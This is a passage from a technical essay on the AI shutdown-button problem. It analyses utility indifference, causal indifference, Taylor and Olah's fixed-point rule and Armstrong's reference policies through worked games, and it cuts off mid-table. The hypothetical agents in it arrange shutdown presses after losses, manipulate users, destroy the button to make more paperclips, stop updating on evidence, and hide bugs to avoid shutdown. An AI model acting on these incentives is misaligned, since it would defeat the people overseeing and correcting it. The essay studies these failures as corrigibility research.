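Soares and colleagues give the example of a coin worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. It could instead build a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so E[N | no press; a₁] is 10, and the agent builds the arm.

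A lottery shows how bad the resulting decisions can be. Suppose that ordinary work is worth 10, and that the agent could give it up for a lottery that pays 100 with a probability of 0.01. Shutdown is worth 0, and nobody will press the button unless the agent arranges it. Played honestly, the lottery is worth 1. If the agent arranges a press whenever it loses, the only case without a press is the one in which it wins, so

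E[N | no press; a₁] = 100.

The agent scores 100 in the 1 percent of cases where it wins. In the other 99 percent it shuts down, and the payment raises its score to 100. It therefore values the plan at 100 and prefers it to work, although the plan yields only 1 on average by its normal utility function. A lottery with a one in a million chance of winning would also score 100.

Arbital's *Corrigibility* entry describes this as using the button as an outcome pump, an imaginary device that produces an unlikely outcome by discarding every case in which that outcome doesn't occur. A real button doesn't discard those cases, so an agent that loses still suffers the loss and must also shut down.

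An agent that can't reach its shutdown button could commit itself to doing something destructive after any disappointment, so that the programmers would press the button. After good news, the agent has the opposite incentive. If the programmers tend to shut it down when it gets something that N scores very highly, it has a reason to change the programmers. Since they don't trust N, those may be the cases in which they need the button most.

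### Replacing the condition with an intervention

The trouble comes from conditioning on "no press", because under the agent's plan the absence of a press is evidence of a win. One can instead intervene on the button when calculating the payment, and treat both cases alike:

U = N(a₁, o, a₂) + E[S | do(press); a₁] if nobody presses the button,

U = S(a₁, o, a₂) + E[N | do(no press); a₁] if somebody does.

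Under do(no press), the button stays unpressed whatever the agent has arranged, and this tells the agent nothing about the lottery. The average value of a ticket is then 1. With shutdown worth 0, the plan to press after a loss scores

0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99.

That is well below the 10 for ordinary work, so the agent goes to work.

But 1.99 is still more than 1, the honest value of the lottery, and the gap widens when the odds are better. With a 50 percent chance of winning, an honest player expects 50. A player who arranges a press after each loss scores

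0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 = 75.

The agent keeps the prize if it wins and receives the lottery's expected value if it loses. If the chance of winning is q, its score is 100 × (2q − q²), the same as an honest player would expect from two tickets when only one can pay out. This can still lead the agent to abandon useful work. A lottery with a 6 percent chance of winning is worth 6, but the arranged presses raise its score to 11.64, which is more than the 10 from useful work.

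The formula fails here because it averages the payment over everything the agent might have observed. The payment could instead depend on what the agent actually observed. After a press, the payment would equal the best the agent could still have achieved by N, given that its ticket had already lost. That is 0, so the agent would gain nothing by arranging a press.

| Plan and payment | 1% chance of winning | 50% chance of winning |
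|---|---|---|
| Honest lottery | 1 | 50 |
| Press after a loss, payment conditional on no press | 100 | 100 |
| Press after a loss, average payment under do(no press) | 1.99 | 75 |
| Press after a loss, payment for the actual result | 1 | 50 |

The last of these payments fits a correction that a reader made in a comment on the Arbital entry. The entry says that the agent acts as if the chance of a press were fixed. The reader thought it more accurate to say that the agent acts as if it were certain that the button does nothing. An agent that believes this can't use the button to turn a loss into a win. It also won't preserve the button unless the designers give it a separate reason to.

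### Causal indifference

Causal indifference, which Carey and Everitt credit to Jessica Taylor, avoids the error in a different way. It puts no payments into the agent's utility function, and has the agent choose its whole policy, covering both actions, to maximise

E[N | do(no press)] + E[S | do(press)].

In the 50 percent lottery, the first term is 50 whether or not the agent has arranged a press after a loss, because the intervention overrides the arrangement. So the score of 75 arises under the formula with the average payment but not under this one. The two formulas give the same result as long as a press is unrelated to how well things go by N or by S. They differ when the agent can link a press to how well things go, which is exactly when it could manage the news.

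Causal indifference also gives the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown. On the building site, it gives machines that halt a score of 9 + 0 = 9 and machines that keep running a score of 10 − 1,000 = −990. Carey and Everitt's proof of obedience therefore assumes less than the proof for utility indifference. It assumes that some policy allows the agent to obey, but not that the policy that is best by N does. The proof for utility indifference also requires every instruction to have some chance of occurring, because an agent can't condition on an event of probability zero. The proof for causal indifference doesn't require this, because the agent can intervene to bring about such an event in its model.

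The agent's preparation covers only what lies between the variable that the designers choose and the shutdown. Carey and Everitt place the intervention at the human's request, so the agent has to maintain everything between the request and the shutdown. If designers placed it at the electrical signal that arrives in the agent's computer, the agent would have no reason to maintain the wire that carries the signal.

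The agent can also affect the request itself. In an example by Carey and Everitt, a system gets a small bonus for manipulating its user. The user normally asks for shutdown whenever they want it, but after being manipulated they fail to ask half the times they want it. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the user to get the bonus, since neither counts its effect on the request, and both then follow an instruction that the manipulation has corrupted. Carey and Everitt exclude such cases from their proofs by assuming that an indifferent agent will leave the human vigilant.

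Adding the two terms also fixes how much the agent cares about each case. The plain sum treats a press and no press as equally likely, and doubling S has the same effect as setting the odds of a press at two to one. If the real chance is one in a thousand, the agent will still prepare for shutdown as though it were one in two. (Taylor and Olah's fixed-point rule would take the odds from the agent's own behaviour.)

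An agent that uses the wrong odds will accept bad bets. Suppose the programmers are certain to press the button, and someone asks the agent for 1 unit of normal utility now in return for 2 units if no press occurs. The agent evaluates N under do(no press), where the deal brings in 2 − 1 = 1, so it accepts and loses 1. The result again depends on where the designers place the intervention. If it changes only the signal inside the agent, and the deal depends on whether the programmers physically push the button, the agent can see that they will push it and turns the deal down. It would still accept a deal that depends on the signal itself. Soares and colleagues mention a similar fault in Armstrong's version of utility indifference, which avoids the failure on the building site but still makes an agent act on incorrect beliefs and take bad gambles.

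### Whether the narrow problem was already solved

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the history of the shutdown button as evidence that corrigibility is hard. According to the passages in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wanted an agent that would let people press a button to switch it from one utility function to another. The agent should also leave the switching code alone if it could edit it, and install the same button on any robots it built. The institute held workshops whose participants included an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, but nobody had a really good idea. The supplement describes one clever scheme as equivalent to an agent that believes a press is impossible. This scheme has the problem of managing the news, because such an agent has a reason to terrify its user after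 every setback so that setbacks coincide with presses.

One reader replied that they had found what looked like a good solution after a few minutes' thought, then learned that it was very similar to Armstrong's utility indifference, together with a known change that prevents managing the news. In their view this "fully solves the narrow problem" of switching between two utility functions at any moment without giving the agent a motive to control the switch. Soares had taken part in the earlier discussion, so the reader wondered why the book presented the problem as open, or at least implied it.

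In one example, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge in London and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice carries a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. If someone presses it when Bob is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 minutes from the cathedral, his reward goes up by £10 to make up for the longer walk. The calculation uses his actual position and the traffic at the time, so he can't profit by arranging for the button to be pressed after a delay. He therefore has no reason to press the button or to stop Alice from pressing it.

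The reader adds that Bob won't spend even one second preparing for a change of destination. He won't take a slightly longer route even if it would keep him close to both places. The reader is right that the payment removes the motive to control the button, at least in a model where the agent can calculate the payment correctly. But Bob still fails one of the supplement's tests, because an agent like him would not spend anything to put the button on its robots.

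Another reader pointed to a proposal by John Wentworth that uses do() where the older scheme used conditional probability, and asked what Yudkowsky or Soares thought of it. Causal indifference, which also uses do(), does make an agent prepare its robots for shutdown, so a fair account of the state of the problem has to include it. But it is not a full solution, because of the bad bets and the manipulated user.

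The supplement also argues that the button stood for a larger problem, and that a name like "preference-learning problem" would have been better than "shutdown problem". The larger problem is how an agent could keep accepting new information about its goals without manipulating the people who supply it, removing the machinery that accepts it, or working out in advance what it would eventually learn and then ignoring those people. A solution for one switch between two known functions might not extend to this.

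Commenters also disagreed about what the failures prove. One critic said that the 2015 paper considers only agents that maximise expected utility, and that the arguments for this restriction are weak. Someone replied that giving up expected utility probably makes the task harder, because one would then need another way to build a useful agent. Another reader pointed to Elliott Thornley's proposal for agents that do not rank every pair of outcomes, which he offers as a way around his own shutdown theorems. A different critic thought that research advanced enough to support the book's claim would look like some twenty papers, each examining a different setting with weaker assumptions.

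Holtman had claimed a fuller solution in 2019. His safety layer extends Armstrong's method, and he proves that agents with it satisfy all five original conditions and a sixth of his own. Unlike the agent on the building site, such an agent has an incentive to protect the main parts of the layer. The proofs hold for a large set of worlds that contain no force hostile enough to break the layer. In a later version of the paper, Holtman reports a case in which an agent meets all six conditions but is still less corrigible than people would want.

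## A paperclip game with four actions

An agent that ignores its influence on a shutdown button still needs to estimate how likely a press is. Under Taylor and Olah's fixed-point rule, its estimate equals the actual probability of a press given how it behaves, but it compares its options as though none of them could change that probability.

### Two draws from the agent's behaviour

The agent may choose at random, so the rule describes its behaviour by a distribution d, which gives each action a probability. To judge d, the agent compares it with every alternative distribution d′ by calculating

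v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], where A ~ d, A′ ~ d′, B ~ P(B | do(A)) and C ~ P(C | do(A′), do(B)).

In the formula, "~" means "drawn at random from". We first draw an action A from d, see what value of the channel B it leads to, and discard A. We then draw a fresh action A′ from d′ and work out the outcome C if the agent does A′ while B keeps the value already obtained. The average utility over many repetitions is v_d(d′). The behaviour d is optimal if it is itself one of the distributions d′ that maximise v_d(d′).

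In terms of the weights Q(b) that an agent gives to each value of the channel, the rule sets

Q(b) = Σ d(a) × P(B=b | do(A=a)).

These weights match how often each value of B occurs when the agent follows d. Other proposals take the weights from a reference policy, which may not resemble what the agent does.

When d′ equals d, A and A′ have the same distribution, but they must still be separate draws. If they were the same action, v_d(d) would be the ordinary expected utility of d, and the agent would be counting its influence on B again. With separate draws, v_d(d) is a pseudo expected utility, the value of the agent's behaviour if we pretend that it does not affect B. This can differ a great deal from the real expected utility.

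### Solving the game

Taylor and Olah illustrate the rule with an agent that has four possible actions. If nobody presses the shutdown button, the agent's utility is the number of paperclips it makes. If someone presses it, paperclips add nothing to the agent's utility, which instead depends on how it shuts down.

| Action | What happens to the button | Utility without a press | Utility with a press | Real utility |
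|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | No press | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | The agent presses it | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | People press it | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | No press | 9 | 0 | 9 |

An ordinary maximiser uses the last column and destroys the button. The fixed-point rule uses the two columns before it, which include combinations that can't occur, such as making 10 paperclips without a button press.

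No single action is optimal. If the agent always shuts down at once, nobody presses the button, and without a press it would do better to make 10 paperclips. If it always makes 10 paperclips, people press the button, and given a press it would do better to shut down at once. If it destroys the button, nobody can press it, and without a press it would do better to make 10 paperclips than 9. If it presses the button itself, shutting down at once would have earned 10 instead of 5.

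The solution is therefore a mixture. Let p be the chance of a press. Shutting down is worth 10p, pressing the button 5p, making 10 paperclips 10(1 − p) and destroying the button 9(1 − p). If p is below one half, making 10 paperclips is the best action, but an agent that always does so makes a press certain, so p would be 1. If p is above one half, shutting down is the best action, but if the agent always shuts down, nobody presses and p would be 0. At exactly one half, shutting down and making 10 paperclips are both worth 5, pressing is worth 2.5 and destroying is worth 4.5. The agent therefore shuts down half the time and makes 10 paperclips the other half, so p is one half, as assumed.

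The agent leaves the button alone because, whatever the chance of a press, destroying the button is worth nine tenths as much as making 10 paperclips, and pressing it is worth half as much as shutting down. Taylor and Olah suggest that the rule might remove any incentive that designers can describe as an effect through B, but they expect B to be hard to define precisely in practice.

By its own utility function, however, the agent does as badly as possible. Its pseudo expected utility is 5, but its real expected utility is 0. Half the time it shuts down although nobody has pressed the button, which yields no utility. The other half it makes paperclips, which lose their value when people press the button. Destroying the button would have given it a real expected utility of 9. Designers who distrust the utility function may not mind this loss, but they would probably mind that the agent does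 no work half the time without being told to stop.

The relative scale of the two utility functions still matters. If each paperclip were worth 3, shutting down and making 10 paperclips would tie when 10p = 30(1 − p), so p would be 0.75 and the agent would work 75 percent of the time. When the two functions are badly scaled, an agent that counts its influence on the button has a reason to block or cause a press, while an agent following the fixed-point rule works too often or too seldom.

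The button is safe only because destroying it leaves the agent with one fewer paperclip. If the agent could turn the button's metal into two extra paperclips, destroying it would yield 11 instead of 9. That would be better than making 10 paperclips at any chance of a press below 1. An agent that always destroys the button also prevents any press, so its behaviour is consistent with the odds it assumes. The rule therefore selects this behaviour, and the agent destroys the button to make 11 paperclips instead of 10.

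A comment under the post gives a simpler case in which pseudo and real utility differ. The agent outputs 0 or 1, and an opponent who sees the output then chooses 0 or 1. The agent's utility is the XOR of the two, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The opponent always copies the agent, so the agent always gets 0. Under the fixed-point rule, the agent chooses 0 and 1 with equal probability and estimates its utility as 0.5. This estimate is wrong in every round, but the agent loses nothing by following the rule, since every behaviour earns 0.

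### Why a solution always exists

Taylor and Olah use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that some distribution always satisfies the rule when there are finitely many actions. *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts* (Halpern, 2018) gives the argument step by step for a closely related rule.

The theorem concerns a set X of points and a function f that assigns to each point x a set f(x) of points in X. It states that some x belongs to its own f(x) if four conditions hold:

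- X is non-empty, closed, bounded and convex, where convex means that it contains every point on the line between any two of its members.
- Each f(x) is non-empty.
- Each f(x) is convex.
- f has a closed graph, which means that if points xₙ approach x, and points yₙ in f(xₙ) approach y, then y is in f(x).

X is the set of all distributions over the agent's actions. With four actions, a distribution is a list of four probabilities that add up to 1, and these lists form a solid tetrahedron, which meets the condition on X. The function f assigns to each behaviour d its best replies, the distributions d′ that maximise v_d(d′). Every d has at least one best reply, because a continuous function on a closed and bounded set reaches a maximum. If two distributions are both best replies, any mixture of them is too, because v_d(d′) is an average of the values of single actions, weighted by d′. The graph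 is closed because v_d(d′) changes continuously with both d and d′. So some d is a best reply to itself, which makes it optimal.

Suppose the agent in the paperclip game chooses only between shutting down and making 10 paperclips. Let x be the probability that it makes paperclips, which is also the chance of a press. The best reply is to always make paperclips if x is below one half and to never make them if x is above it. At one half, any probability is a best reply. On a graph, the best reply runs along the top, drops vertically at one half and then runs along the bottom. It crosses the diagonal, where the best reply equals x, at one half, so making paperclips with probability one half is a best reply to itself. Without randomising, the agent could only set x to 0 or 1, and neither is a best reply to itself.

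The agent must therefore be able to randomise, and Halpern adds two requirements. Randomising must carry no penalty, and the agent's expectations about the world when it randomises must be the average of what it would expect after each action in the mixture. Taylor and Olah's formula meets the second requirement because B responds only to the action that the agent draws.

A real operator might not behave this way. Suppose people also inspect the agent's program and press the button whenever they find that it chooses at random. Any mixture then guarantees a press, and if the button will be pressed, the agent should shut down. But shutting down for certain is not optimal either, and neither is any other single action, so the game has no solution. A small penalty for randomising also removes the solution, because at one half either action alone would beat the mixture. Halpern describes the same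 effect in rock-paper-scissors, where penalising players for randomising leaves no equilibrium. He does not think such penalties far-fetched, since randomising takes mental effort.

The fixed-point rule can also have several solutions. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, describes a "nice demon" who rewards people for doing what it predicted. A channel can work in a similar way. Suppose an agent writes its reports in one of two file formats, and its operators buy software for whichever format it used. A report in the old format is worth 1 if they have the old software, a report in the new format is worth 2 if they have the new software, and a mismatch is worth nothing. Always using the new format satisfies the rule, but so does always using the old one, because a report in the new format would be worthless to operators with the old software. A mixture that uses the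 old format two thirds of the time also satisfies it. Taylor and Olah give no way to choose among such solutions, so an agent could follow their rule and stay with the old format forever.

Finding a solution is usually hard, too. Taylor and Olah show that a method for finding Nash equilibria, in which no player in a game would gain by changing only their own strategy, would also find an optimal distribution. They add that the rule still makes sense for an agent that finds only an approximate solution.

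### Ten steps and a correction

In a longer version of the game, the agent has 10 steps. At each step it can make a paperclip, press the button, destroy the button or shut down for the rest of the game. People press the button once the agent has made 8 paperclips, unless the agent has destroyed it, and the agent can see whether they have pressed it. The agent's utility is the number of paperclips if the button is not pressed, and the number of steps it spends shut down if the button is pressed.

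The agent now chooses a policy, a plan for what to do in every situation. One of the comments extends the rule to policies by defining

v_π(π′) = Σ P(B=b | π) × E[U(C) | do(B=b), π′].

Here π is the agent's policy, π′ is an alternative, and b records at which steps, if any, somebody presses the button. As before, π is optimal if it is a best reply to itself.

Taylor and Olah thought that the agent could make 7 paperclips half the time and 8 the other half, and then shut down. A press follows 8 paperclips but not 7, so the chance of a press would be one half. The agent would make 7.5 paperclips on average and be off for 2.5 steps, which gives a pseudo value of 0.5 × 7.5 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 5.

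A commenter pointed out a better response to the same probability of a button press. The agent can make 8 paperclips and then look at the button. If somebody has pressed it, the agent shuts down for the last two steps. If not, it makes two more paperclips. The expected value is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6, so the mixture of 7 and 8 is not optimal.

The discussion then led to a corrected solution. Pressing or destroying the button wastes a step, and the agent should always shut down once it sees a press. The remaining plans differ only in how many paperclips the agent sets out to make. Let p be the chance that people press the button at the eighth step.

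| Plan | Pseudo value | Pseudo value when p = 5/9 |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | 10p | 5.56 |
| Make 8 paperclips, then shut down | 8 − 6p | 4.67 |
| Make 9 paperclips, but stop after a press | 9 − 7p | 5.11 |
| Make 10 paperclips, but stop after a press | 10 − 8p | 5.56 |

For any p, either shutting down at once or making 8 paperclips is at least as good as any plan to make between 1 and 7. The first and last plans in the table tie when 10p = 10 − 8p, so p = 5/9. If p were lower, the agent would always set out to make 10 paperclips, and a press would be certain. If p were higher, the agent would always shut down at once, and nobody would press. So with probability 5/9 the agent makes paperclips until it sees a press, and with probability 4/9 it shuts down at once.

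The agent's pseudo expected utility is 50/9, or about 5.56. In reality, when it starts making paperclips, people press the button at the eighth step and it shuts down for the last two steps, which earns 2. When it shuts down at once, it earns 0. Its actual expected utility is therefore 5/9 × 2 = 10/9, or about 1.11. It would actually have earned 9 if it had destroyed the button at the first step and made 9 paperclips.

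The correction also makes the agent's behaviour look better than Taylor and Olah feared. They believed that other solutions would have the agent make 7 paperclips half the time and 10 the other half, which means continuing after people had pressed the button. They could not find another reflectively stable rule that would prevent this. The corrected solution avoids the problem because further paperclips are worth nothing to the agent once it has seen a press, so if it works at all, it continues until people tell it to stop.

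### Disregarding signs of a coming press

An agent that is making its seventh paperclip is following a plan that makes a press certain, but under the rule it still gives a press a probability of 5/9. It also disregards evidence that has nothing to do with its own actions. In the coin game described earlier, people press the button only if a coin lands heads, a paperclip is worth 3 with a press, and a staple is worth 2 without one. Nothing the agent does changes the chance of a press, so the formula becomes

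v_π(π′) = ½ × [3 × P(paperclip | π′) + 2 × P(staple | π′)].

The coin no longer appears in this formula. Only the overall probability of making each object matters, although the agent sees the coin before it chooses.

| Plan | Pseudo value | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| Always make a paperclip | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Always make a staple | 1 | 1 |
| Paperclip on heads, staple on tails | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Staple on heads, paperclip on tails | 1.25 | 0 |

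The best and worst plans get the same pseudo value, and the agent always makes paperclips. If the two objects were worth the same, all four plans would tie, so the agent might respond correctly to the coin or get it backwards.

The agent loses 1 because the intervention cuts the button off from all of its causes, including the coin. But the aim was to ignore the agent's *influence* on the button, and here the agent has none. The defence that the coin matters only through the button doesn't account for this.

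The critics, who want an agent to heed signs of a coming shutdown, had more practical cases in mind. People might visibly reach for the button several turns before they press it. They might also decide to press it because the agent has been struck by lightning or is making far too many paperclips.

In the discussion under *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, one participant suggested that an agent could use such signs by updating, at each step, on everything it has done and seen so far, and disregarding only the influence of the action it is about to take. After doing something that might provoke a button press, it would expect one and look at the button. Someone replied that they welcomed the use of evidence but doubted the agent would keep updating like this, because an agent that treats the button as independent of its actions may prefer to fix its present estimate permanently.

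The coin game illustrates this worry. Before the coin lands, the agent assigns a 50 percent probability to a press. If it keeps the ability to update, it will make a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails, and it gives this plan a pseudo value of 1.25. If it removes that ability and always makes paperclips, the pseudo value is 1.5. It would therefore give up as much as 0.25 to remove the ability, although doing so lowers its actual value by 1. Designers who want the agent to heed warning signs would also have to prevent it from removing its ability to update.

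*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* describes two more failures that result from cutting the button off from its causes. The post imitates the intervention with a hidden die. On very rare rolls, a mechanism either jams the button or pushes it down, and the agent's utility function counts only those cases. Force on the button makes no difference in them, so the agent has no reason to push the button or protect it from being pushed. If the designers weight the two cases by the actual chance of a press, they get a version of the fixed-point rule.

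Such an agent makes bad bets. Suppose a person reaches for the button half the time, and the button goes down exactly when they reach for it. The agent correctly assigns a one-half chance to a press but treats the press as independent of the reaching, so it assigns a 25 percent chance to the person reaching and the button staying up. That never happens, yet the agent would give something up for a bet that pays only if it does. Taking the odds from the agent's own behaviour corrects its estimate of how often the button is pressed, but not its beliefs about what else happens when it is.

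The other failure is more dangerous. When the button jams, people who tried to press it may try to stop the agent by other means, such as bombs. These attempts lower the agent's normal utility, so even though it leaves the button alone, it has a reason to prevent them, for instance by manipulating people beforehand. Designers could tell people not to react if the button fails, but the post calls this "both brittle and unrealistic".

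### Ratifiability and Death in Damascus

Philosophers had studied a similar condition long before anyone applied it to shutdown buttons. Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1983 that people should choose acts that are ratifiable. As Halpern quotes him, such an act is best for "the person you expect to be when you will have chosen". Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, expresses the idea with the formula

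U_A(A′) = Σ P(Bᵢ | A) × U(A′, Bᵢ).

This is the value of an alternative act A′, given what choosing A would reveal about the state of the world Bᵢ. A is ratifiable if no alternative has a higher value than A. Likewise, in v_d(d′), the agent's behaviour d fixes the weights on B, and the alternatives are compared using those weights. This is why Halpern's proof works for both rules.

Harper's main example is Death in Damascus, the puzzle that Arbital uses as an analogy for self-doubt. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper (1978) suppose that Death works from an appointment book compiled weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions. The man dies only if he is in the city that the book names.

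Harper sets the utility of meeting Death at −100 and that of escaping at 0. If the man decides to stay in Damascus, he gains evidence that Death will be there, so Aleppo looks better. If he decides on Aleppo, Damascus looks better. Neither choice is ratifiable, but tossing a fair coin is. Harper describes how a man who reasons back and forth would arrive at the same mixture. If he leans 60 percent towards staying, leaving looks better, so he leans back until he reaches one half.

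The coin toss has a real expected utility of −50 because Harper assumes that Death can predict that the man will toss a coin, but not how it will land. In the paperclip game, people press the button after the agent has acted, so they respond to the result of the coin toss, and the mixture has a pseudo value of 5 but a real value of 0. The XOR game is like Death in Damascus with a Death who follows the man instead of predicting him. Tossing a coin would then not help the man, though by the fixed-point rule he would still value it at −50.

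Philosophers disagree about whether a rational choice has to be ratifiable. Harper thinks it does, because anyone who commits to an unratifiable act immediately has evidence that the commitment was a mistake. Rabinowicz once gave this kind of stability some weight, but came to think it provides no reason for or against an option. Halpern would have people choose the best act by causal decision theory and accept any regret that follows. These objections matter less for Taylor and Olah's rule, which uses the condition to keep the agent's estimate of the chance of a button press in line with how the agent actually behaves. If the estimate came from random actions that never alarmed anyone, the agent might be so sure it wouldn't be shut down that it never looked at the button.

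Under the fixed-point rule, Taylor and Olah's agent treats the shutdown button as if it were outside the agent's influence, which causal decision theory would not do. In Skyrms's version of causal decision theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, an agent gives the factors outside its influence the same probabilities whichever act it considers, and lets the probabilities of the others depend on the act. Skyrms's definition of ratifiability likewise uses only states that are "outside the influence of the decision-maker", such as Death's appointment book. The agent can influence the shutdown button, so if it follows causal decision theory, it lets the chance of a press vary with its action and destroys the button.

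David Lewis's version of causal decision theory makes the pretence explicit. His agent assigns probabilities to dependency hypotheses. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* quotes his definition of these as maximally specific propositions about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its present actions. In the paperclip game, the true hypothesis includes the facts that making 10 paperclips leads to a press and that destroying the button prevents one. Under the fixed-point rule, the agent in effect replaces this hypothesis with two false ones, that a press will come whatever it does and that no press will come whatever it does, and gives each a probability of one half.

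The difference affects what an agent will pay for. The blog post *Dicing with death* discusses Arif Ahmed's (2014) version of the Damascus case, in which the man can pay a small fee to let a coin that Death can't predict choose his city. This cuts his risk of dying from nearly 100 percent to 50 percent, yet causal decision theory seems to advise against it. If he is undecided, he already thinks he has a 50 percent chance of surviving in either city, and paying the fee would not change where Death is waiting.

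Suppose the agent in the XOR game could give up 0.1 utility to hide its output until the opponent has answered. An agent that follows causal decision theory would do so, because hiding the output changes what the opponent does and raises the agent's real expected utility from 0 to 0.4. Under the fixed-point rule, the agent refuses, because it already values its position at 0.5 and doesn't count any benefit from changing the opponent's answer. If the opponent is an overseer, designers would want the agent to refuse, because otherwise it would give up utility to keep the overseer from seeing what it does.

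## Assuming the channel follows a fixed reference policy

Under the fixed-point rule, the agent's behaviour determines how likely it thinks a button press is, and that likelihood in turn determines its behaviour. Stuart Armstrong's *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a 2016 response to Taylor and Olah, proposes avoiding this circularity by using two distributions over the agent's actions. The agent optimises one and assumes that B comes out as it would under the other, a reference policy that stays fixed.

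If the reference policy takes each action a′ with probability r(a′), the agent picks the action a that maximises

V_r(a) = Σ Q_r(b) × E[U(C) | do(A=a), do(B=b)],

where Q_r(b) = Σ r(a′) × P(B=b | do(A=a′)).

The fixed-point rule replaces r with the agent's own behaviour d, which must be a best reply to the weights that d produces. With a fixed r, the agent only has to calculate one number for each action and choose the action with the highest number. It never needs to randomise or search for an equilibrium. Armstrong's original version conditions on B=b, whereas this one intervenes to set B=b, so the original is vulnerable to the lottery trick that defeats the compensating payment.

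Armstrong suspected that his rule might behave oddly, because there may be no natural reference policy. The choice matters in the four-action paperclip game, where the agent makes 10 paperclips if the reference policy makes a press less than 50 percent likely, and shuts down if a press is more likely than that. Path-specific objectives need a similar baseline.

| Reference policy | Assumed chance of a press | What the agent does | Actual chance of a press |
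|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | 0 | Makes 10 paperclips | 1 |
| Press the button, then shut down | 1 | Shuts down at once | 0 |
| Make 10 paperclips | 1 | Shuts down at once | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | 0 | Makes 10 paperclips | 1 |
| Each of the four equally often | 1/2 | Either of these | 0 or 1 |

In the first four rows, the agent is certain about the button but wrong. An agent like this is useful only if it notices when people press the button. However, it never destroys the button, and designers can decide in advance whether the agent works. With "shut down at once" as the reference policy, the agent always works until people press the button, while under the fixed-point rule it shuts down half the time without being told to.

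### A button that the agent never checks

One commenter on Armstrong's note doubted that it would. Suppose the reference policy acts at random, and people never press the button when the agent acts at random. The agent is then confident that nobody will press it, so it makes no effort to find out whether somebody has.

We can quantify this with the ten-step game, in which people press the button after the eighth paperclip. For simplicity, suppose the agent can only make paperclips or shut down, and loses 0.1 by checking the button.

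Suppose the reference policy tosses a fair coin at each step to decide whether to make a paperclip. It makes eight in a row with probability 1/256, so the agent assumes a press has that probability. If the agent checks after the eighth paperclip and finds a press, it can shut down for the last two steps, which is worth 2. But it expects to gain only 2/256, or about 0.008, from checking, so it doesn't check. It makes all ten paperclips, the last two after people have told it to stop.

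Under the fixed-point rule, the agent would put the chance of a press in this game at 0.55. Checking would then be worth 1.1, and the agent would check whenever it made eight paperclips.

### Updating, and a motive to stop updating

One participant in the discussion proposed recalculating the chance of a press at every step, given everything the agent had done and seen, and treating only its next action as random. After doing something that might provoke a press, the agent would look at the button, even if it hadn't expected to beforehand. Another participant replied that randomising the next action isn't enough, because the chance of a press also depends on what the agent does later. The reference policy therefore has to cover the rest of the game.

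The coin-tossing policy covers this case. After six paperclips, the reference policy would reach eight with probability 1/4, and after seven it would reach eight with probability 1/2. After the eighth, the agent is certain that a press will happen, so it shuts down for the last two steps without needing to check.

But at the start, the agent gives a press a probability of 1/256 no matter how many paperclips it makes, so it regards its later certainty as a mistake. If it keeps updating, it will stop after eight paperclips, which it values at 8 × 255/256 + 2/256, or about 7.98. If it rewrote itself to keep the first estimate, it would make all ten, which it values at 10 × 255/256, or about 9.96. It would therefore give up almost 2 units of utility to stop itself from updating. In reality, the rewrite would reduce its utility from 2 to 0.

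The agent in the previous section's coin game had a similar motive to ignore outside evidence. Here the agent wants to ignore evidence from its own actions, which is harder for designers to excuse. The participant who proposed updating also wondered about an agent that types a message one bit at a time and treats each bit as having no effect on B. This agent would never choose a bit for its effect on B, but it would keep revising its estimate of B as it typed.

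Another suggestion was to use a reference policy that predicts well what the agent will do when it uses that policy. A more capable AI that only answers questions might supply the prediction for a weaker one that acts. In the four-action game, however, the prediction can be accurate only if it puts the chance of a press at one half and the agent breaks the resulting tie evenly. An accurate reference policy is therefore a solution to the fixed-point rule, and the stronger AI would only be finding that solution for the agent.

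### Two players in one agent

Armstrong later showed that one can read all these rules as ways of playing a game between two imaginary players. The first player chooses the action a that affects C directly, and the second chooses the action a′ that sets B. The first player's payoff is

G(a, a′) = Σ P(B=b | do(A=a′)) × E[U(C) | do(A=a), do(B=b)].

The second player's payoff is G(a′, a), which makes the game symmetric. There is only one agent and one action, so the actual utilities are on the diagonal of the payoff table, where a = a′.

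In the bug example, where reporting raises the chance of shutdown from 10 to 50 percent, the first player's payoffs are:

| | Second player reports | Second player hides |
|---|---|---|
| First player reports | −5 | 3 |
| First player hides | −10 | −2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Hiding the bug is cooperation because it keeps the chance of shutdown low for the other player. An ordinary maximiser compares only −5 with −2, so it hides the bug. An agent that ignores the channel takes the second player's choice as given, so it reports the bug. It thereby defects against itself, which is what designers want if they want to hear about bugs.

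Armstrong compares five methods. They differ in how they let the agent choose the joint distribution of a and a′:

- Ordinary maximisation requires a and a′ to be the same.
- Free choice of both lets the agent pick whichever pair has the highest payoff.
- A single optimised distribution has the agent choose one distribution, draw a and a′ from it separately and maximise the average payoff.
- The fixed-point rule also draws both from one distribution, but requires only that the agent could not gain by changing the distribution of a alone.
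- A fixed reference policy supplies a′, and the agent chooses a.

Armstrong tries them on the prisoner's dilemma and two other games. In a stag hunt, say two hunters get 3 each if both hunt the stag, but one who hunts it alone gets nothing. A hunter who goes for a hare gets 2 whatever the other does. In what he calls a skew coordination game, two players choose between l and r, and each gets 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match.

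| Method | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Skew coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maximisation | Stag | Cooperate | l or r |
| Free choice of both | Stag, assuming stag | Defect, assuming cooperation | One action, assuming the other |
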